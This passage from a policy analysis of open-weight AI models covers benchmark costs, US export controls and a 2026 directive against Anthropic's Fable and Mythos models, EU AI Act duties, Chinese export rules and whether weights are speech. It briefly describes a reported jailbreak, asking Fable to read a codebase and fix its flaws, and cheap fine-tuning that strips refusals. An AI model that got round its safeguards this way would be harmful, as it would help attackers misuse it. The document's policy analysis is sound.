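| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Open | 0.68 | $10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | At least $9 |

The top scores are too close to rank the models, and a second run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70. The models differ far more in cost. The result for Qwen 3.8 27B may matter most to a small company, because that model can run on a good laptop. The researchers, who work for a security company, gave the models more steps than the benchmark normally allows, but the best open and closed models were still about equal under the usual limit.

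These results make it hard to argue that defenders need closed models for routine work. They are weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws, and the test did not include Mythos or Fable. A cheap model can also cost more overall if its mistakes take up engineers' time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) therefore predicts that open models will be most useful for parts of the job, such as initial filtering, drafting repairs and examining private code.

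Defence is much slower in biology. Amodei worries that capable models could soon help people turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This makes the signatories' argument that defenders need the same models as attackers much weaker in biology.

### Facts and values

Some of the disagreement is factual, and better evidence could settle it. The signatories expect outside scrutiny to produce better safeguards, and Amodei doubts it. So far openness has helped researchers discover how easily people can remove safeguards from open models, but it has not helped them build lasting ones. The evidence on software security is more favourable to the signatories, at least for everyday defence.

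Amodei wants testing before release to answer such questions. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for marginal risk. Regulators may act too late if they wait for demonstrated harm, but requiring proof of safety first may block harmless models indefinitely.

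The two sides also disagree about which dangers matter most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with distributing power and reducing single points of failure, but also warns of tampering. Suppose two officials agree that publishing a model would add a 0.1% annual chance of a catastrophic attack, and that withholding it would leave three companies deciding who may use the best AI. They could still vote differently, because they may disagree about how much risk of an attack is worth accepting to avoid that concentration of power.

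Both sides fear concentrated power, but the signatories worry about a few AI companies holding it, while Amodei worries mainly about authoritarian states. Trusted-access programmes offer a partial compromise on defence, but the company still decides whom to trust, which is exactly what many supporters of open weights object to. Restrictions mostly hurt those who would have used the model, while an attack made possible by its release could hurt people who never had any use for it.

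## Can governments restrict the publication of weights?

A government can forbid a company to publish a model's weights, but the ban works only if the government can punish the company and acts before the weights are out. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general ban on publishing weights. China, whose companies make the strongest open-weight models, had proposed export rules that might require a licence for some releases.

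### Where a government can act

| Point of control | What a government could stop | What would remain once copies are abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | New releases by companies in its territory | Foreign companies' releases and all earlier ones |
| Hosting site | Easy downloads from sites under its jurisdiction | Foreign sites and direct transfers between users |
| User | Use by businesses that fear prosecution | Private use at home and all use abroad |
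| Government purchasing | Use by its own agencies and their contractors | Everyone else's use |
| Chips | Some training of future models and some large-scale hosting | Existing copies, and models small enough for ordinary computers |

A rule for developers is the simplest to enforce, because any company that can train a large model has an address, staff and money to lose. But a US rule would now miss the most capable open models. In early December, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. An essay in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would push governments, universities and startups elsewhere towards Chinese models. This argument is convincing for models like Ergo, but much less so for a future American model well beyond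 anything Chinese companies have published, because its developer would be the only source of open weights that capable.

Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey a valid US order to remove a model. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China, where the authorities have blocked Hugging Face since 2023. Users can also send each other the files directly, as they did with LLaMA.

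A ban on using published weights would mostly affect large companies, which have lawyers and auditors. Individuals would be very hard to catch, because once they have downloaded a model they can run it without contacting anyone. At one gigabit per second, K3 takes about three and a half hours to download, and a compressed copy of Qwen 3.8 27B takes about two minutes. In January 2025, US senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban on importing Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, but Congress did not pass it.

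Refusing to buy a model is easier, because a government needs no new power over the public to decide what its own staff use. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices the same month. A purchasing rule can also influence contractors, who may not want to maintain separate software for government and other customers. It has little effect on anyone who doesn't want government business.

Chips are the only physical item in the table, and few companies can make the best ones. Chip controls work slowly, though, and cannot disable a model that somebody has already downloaded. They can make it harder to run a model as large as K3, but not one that fits on a laptop.

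### American policy before 2026

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, to study models with widely available weights. NTIA's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the evidence instead of restricting such models immediately, as ComplexDiscovery notes. The government would collect information about risks and benefits, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and restrict releases if the risks grew enough.

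This plan was reasonable in 2024, when open models were poor at hacking, but it depended on someone continuing the monitoring. The joint British and American tests of K3 in July 2026 are a good example of what NTIA wanted. However, the results came out after Moonshot had announced the model, and no American agency had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing it.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls on technology with civilian and military uses, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework is best known for limiting chip exports, but it was also the first US rule to control the export of weights. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,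 so the rule would not have covered it even if Meta had kept its weights private.

The bureau exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. Developers could fine-tune a published model without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

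Another exemption covered any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free. Each strong open release would have exempted more closed models, so a foreign developer could have loosened American export controls by releasing one. If the rule were still in force, a company could export any closed model that K3.1 Pro outperformed, however much computing had gone into it.

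On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Some critics had opposed export controls on open models in principle. Just Security published an essay calling such controls porous and recommending that developers choose how to release each model according to its risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries.

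### The June 2026 order and directive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, it directs the Treasury and three security and standards agencies to develop classified tests for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting computer crimes committed with AI.

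Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. But a voluntary American programme has no effect on foreign developers that don't take part. In late July the agencies had not yet decided which models the programme covered, and the Congressional Research Service had raised questions about its funding and scope.

Ten days after the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used its existing export powers to require licences for two models. Anthropic received the directive by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The directive barred every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model without a licence.

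According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, Anthropic switched off both models worldwide, including for Americans, because it could not check each customer's nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a general shutdown, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

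Commerce did not explain its security concern in the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company believed somebody had shown the government a way of getting around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak), which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

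Anthropic conceded that Fable's safeguards were imperfect. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. But the company expected somebody to find one eventually, and believed that every developer's safeguards had narrower weaknesses. So it also relied on monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

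Anthropic objected that a standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers if it applied to everyone. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear standards and technical evidence. Its account of the jailbreak is one-sided, since the government had given it only verbal evidence and may have known more. But its point about the standard is sound. No open-weight model could meet that standard, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

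The day after the shutdown, Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which was also good at finding flaws. Foreign nationals who had just lost access to Fable could download it.

Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason, but the government may also have lifted the order because it got the safeguards it wanted. If so, the directive was effective in pressuring the developer of a hosted model. The same pressure would not have changed the safeguards on downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

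### Why export law treats published weights differently

Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company exports technology when it reveals that technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. This explains why the directive applied to Anthropic's own employees. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company that a particular export needs a licence, without first issuing a general regulation. The June letter resembles this kind of notice.

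Letting somebody use a hosted model is less clearly an export. A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In earlier guidance on cloud services, Commerce generally distinguished using software remotely from receiving a copy of it. The government could argue that some answers, such as a working program for attacking a computer system, are themselves controlled technology. But that argument better supports an order limited to dangerous answers than one that also covered harmless ones.

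Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Commerce withdrew the directive before any court ruled on it. The government could therefore try the same approach again, and a company that received such a letter would have little guidance on whether it had to comply.

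Published weights fall outside export regulations, which generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting who may pass it on. A licence requirement for foreigners would make little practical sense anyway, since they can already download the weights.

Oddly, this means that a developer that monitors its users and can ban them may need a licence to serve foreigners, while one that gives up all control by publishing the weights may not. But the exclusion for published material is a regulation, and Commerce can change it. Commerce has long had separate rules for published encryption software, and for years it required some publishers to notify the government. It could require a licence before a company first publishes a particularly dangerous model, though publishers would probably challenge that in court.

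### Threats against Chinese models

In July 2026, officials who accused Chinese companies of distilling American models began to suggest punishing them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned on 22 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". He also said "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) takes this remark as evidence that the White House saw Chinese models partly as a trade problem, like goods sold cheaply to drive out competitors.

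Neither threatened measure would fully stop Americans from using K3. American companies need a licence to export certain goods to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Adding Moonshot to the list would make it harder for the company to buy chips and software but, as ComplexDiscovery points out, would not forbid Americans to download its weights. Sanctions could forbid Americans to do business with Moonshot, including paying for its hosted service or signing the separate agreement that its model licence requires of large hosts.

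A free download from an American website is a harder case, because the user pays Moonshot nothing and may have no contact with it. The law behind most US sanctions also protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this protection when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Weights might qualify as informational materials, but no court has ruled on this.

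Truth on the Market argues that competition doesn't need protection from free models. If customers still pay extra for the best closed models, the free ones are little threat, and if customers switch, they have decided that the extra quality isn't worth the price. This answers the complaint about cheap exports well, but it doesn't address security. It also assumes that the Chinese companies compete fairly, which the officials disputed.

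An essay in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that the industry's July campaign against restrictions went too far if it meant exempting those models from risk rules. It argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. This requirement is fairer than treating Chinese weights as a separate category, since an American open-weight model with the same abilities is just as easy to misuse. But it would be as hard to enforce against a company in Beijing as a ban.

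At the end of July, the sanctions and restrictions were still only threats. As far as public reports show, by early December the government had not imposed a general ban on Americans using Chinese open-weight models, and its main new rule concerned chips.

### The November rule on remote chips

Export controls had made it difficult for Chinese companies to import Nvidia's best chips, but a company in Beijing could rent them in another country and send its training code over the internet. In July Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, also accused it of using restricted Nvidia GB300 chips through facilities in Thailand. ComplexDiscovery cites reports that the Commerce Department was investigating.

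The department responded on 16 November with an interim final rule on this kind of remote access, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that data centres need a licence for advanced AI chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.

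Commerce has a stronger legal position here than it did with Fable, because the licence applies to chips, which are physical goods that have to be shipped. Commerce can also refuse to let a data centre buy more chips. Enforcement still depends on the data centre knowing who its customers are, and a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered elsewhere, much as it could reach Claude through a proxy.

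The rule could slow future open releases. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

Chip controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish weights. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets outside hosts use their own chips to run a model for people the developer could not serve. So tighter controls could delay Moonshot's next model but also make the company more likely to publish the weights.

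### Are weights speech?

An American law that required permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and US courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get official permission before publishing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

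The closest precedents are about encryption. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a weapon, so posting it online could require an arms export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued the government in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It held that his source code was speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion, no firm deadlines and little oversight by judges.

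*Bernstein* leaves the question open, though supporters of open weights sometimes treat it as having settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The panel had also limited its decision to source code, which people can read, and expressed no view on compiled code, which is meant for machines.

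Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs for a course. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court sent the question of whether the export rules were unconstitutional back to the lower court.

The government won other cases. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption code, but not a floppy disk with the same code. A federal judge upheld the restriction on the disk in 1996. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order barring the hacker magazine *2600* from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but held that the law targeted what the program did, not the information it conveyed to readers.

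Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Nobody could read all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights, which would take about 89,000 years at one per second. The training program set the individual numbers, so nobody chose them to express an idea. Publishing weights is therefore arguably more like distributing a machine than publishing an essay.

The opposite argument is that researchers learn from weights, though they need software to do it. They compare models, trace how a model reaches an answer and check one another's results. Researchers also use software to learn from large scientific datasets, whose numbers nobody reads one by one. Weights also reflect some human judgement, because a developer's choices about training affect what a model tends to write. A court could accept all this and still allow some restrictions, as the Second Circuit did.

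The outcome would then depend largely on why the government wanted to restrict a model. Courts usually apply an intermediate test to rules aimed at what something does, which requires the government to show that the danger is real, that the rule would directly and materially reduce it, and that the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule based on a model's tested ability to attack computer networks might pass, but one meant to stop models from expressing certain opinions would face a much stricter test and would probably fail.

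The weak evidence on marginal risk would seriously weaken the government's case even under the easier test. Officials would have to explain what a ban achieves when a similar model is already available from another country. Their case would be strongest for an American model with a dangerous ability that no published model has, and weakest for a Chinese model that thousands of people already have copies of.

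A Chinese company publishing from abroad has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have some right to receive foreign material. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. But in January 2025 the Court sided with the government and upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned. The Court relied mainly on the risk that China would obtain data about 170 million American users. That reasoning applies to Moonshot's hosted service, but it applies poorly when an American company runs K3 on its own machines, which need not send anything to China.

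Courts can also uphold or strike down licensing rules because of their procedures. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and go promptly to a judge. An AI licensing law with similar safeguards would avoid some of the defects the panel found in Bernstein's case. It would also address Anthropic's complaint that it had lost two models over a security concern nobody had explained in writing.

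The encryption dispute also shows that a publication ban can work poorly. Printed books were exempt, so supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code on paper in 1997 and took it to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages back into a computer. Weights are far too large to print, but sending them online is much easier than printing and scanning code.

### The European Union's partial exemption

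The European Union lets developers publish weights without a licence, but its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer "general-purpose" models, a category that includes nearly all the models people use as chatbots. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies that put models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

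| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Free and open-source model | Either kind, with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

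The lighter rules make sense because people can study an open model themselves, and its developer may not know who is building on it. A foreign developer of an exempt model also doesn't have to appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a data summary, since people can't work out either from the weights.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the weights under a free and open-source licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements for some uses. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign one, so Moonshot probably cannot claim the exemption, even though anyone can download the model.

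The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, and can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with fewer operations as posing systemic risk. At roughly six operations per weight per training token, some well-known open models are above the threshold and others are below it.

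| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Apertus, largest version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so by this formula it would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. That is only slightly more than the models in the table used, so K3 very likely crossed it.

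A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold, but the threshold is a poor measure of danger. Training DeepSeek V3 took less than a tenth of the operations used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, mostly because V3 uses a small part of its weights at a time, yet it was good enough to be the base for R1. Distillation makes the problem worse, since a model can gain skills from a larger one without much computing. The Commission has said the threshold is under review. It can also designate individual models, which partly fixes the problem, though regulators would have to notice the model first.

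The threshold also does little about people who modify open models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For Apertus, that is about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The $10 fine-tuning run on 10 million tokens would use about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, roughly 500,000 times less. Someone who removes a model's refusals this cheaply would therefore not count as its new developer, although criminal law would still apply to whatever they did with it.

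The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it restrict or withdraw a model. Most large companies want access to the European market, so these powers give them a good reason to test a model before publishing it. A withdrawal order would remove official downloads and make European businesses wary of using the model, but it would not affect private copies. A small Chinese developer with no staff or revenue in Europe might also ignore the fine.

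### China's support for openness, and its limits

The Chinese government can control Chinese releases much more directly, and so far it has mostly encouraged them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster disagrees because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The phrase about openness dates from China's 2017 AI plan, before modern language models existed, and refers to more than publishing weights.

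Webster says open models benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world and helping its startups attract investors and staff. They also put pressure on the high prices that American companies charge, and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. Since Beijing could stop a release by law or by informal pressure, he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. That is plausible, although officials may instead have been slow to assess the models or unable to agree.

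Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown. The best models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organise opposition would still have to reach people through heavily monitored Chinese platforms. He thinks a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

Signs of tighter control appeared in the same month as Xi's speech. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026) describes reports that regulators had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about controls on advanced models and important training data. According to Reuters reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the discussions covered limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

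On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled exports. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including large models, AI agents and the management of large groups of chips. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban 14 of the 40 from export and restrict the other 26. The banned items would include core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve the armed forces or critical infrastructure.

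Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack important systems, and that the revision was not aimed at any country. The draft came about two months after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which is very good at building such attacks. But the July discussions came before that announcement, so GLM-5.3 cannot be the whole explanation.

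The draft treats services and weights in almost the opposite way to the American directive in June. The controls would not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, but they would apply to a company that installed a model containing restricted technology overseas. Alibaba or DeepSeek could therefore sell access to their models abroad without handing over the underlying technology, and could still cut off a customer.

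Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would stay exempt, so the draft would not affect copies of K3. It is less clear how the draft would treat new releases. AsiaOne reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need a licence before first publishing a model that contains a listed technology. The ministry could then approve almost every application and still refuse the few models it considered most dangerous or most valuable. Chinese exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day the draft came out, and the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

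CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from October 2026, treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long support for openness, and examines what that would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI without depending on a foreign power. The exemptions suggest that Beijing is not ending open releases entirely. But a country that relies on Chinese weights might never receive the weights of K3's successor, and would then have to use a Chinese company's hosted service, pay an American company for its service, or settle for a weaker open model from elsewhere.

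An effective limit on the most capable open models would probably need both the US and Chinese governments, since either could undo the other's restrictions by letting its own companies publish weights. AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither step restricts the publication of weights, and each government still has reason to want its companies' models used worldwide.
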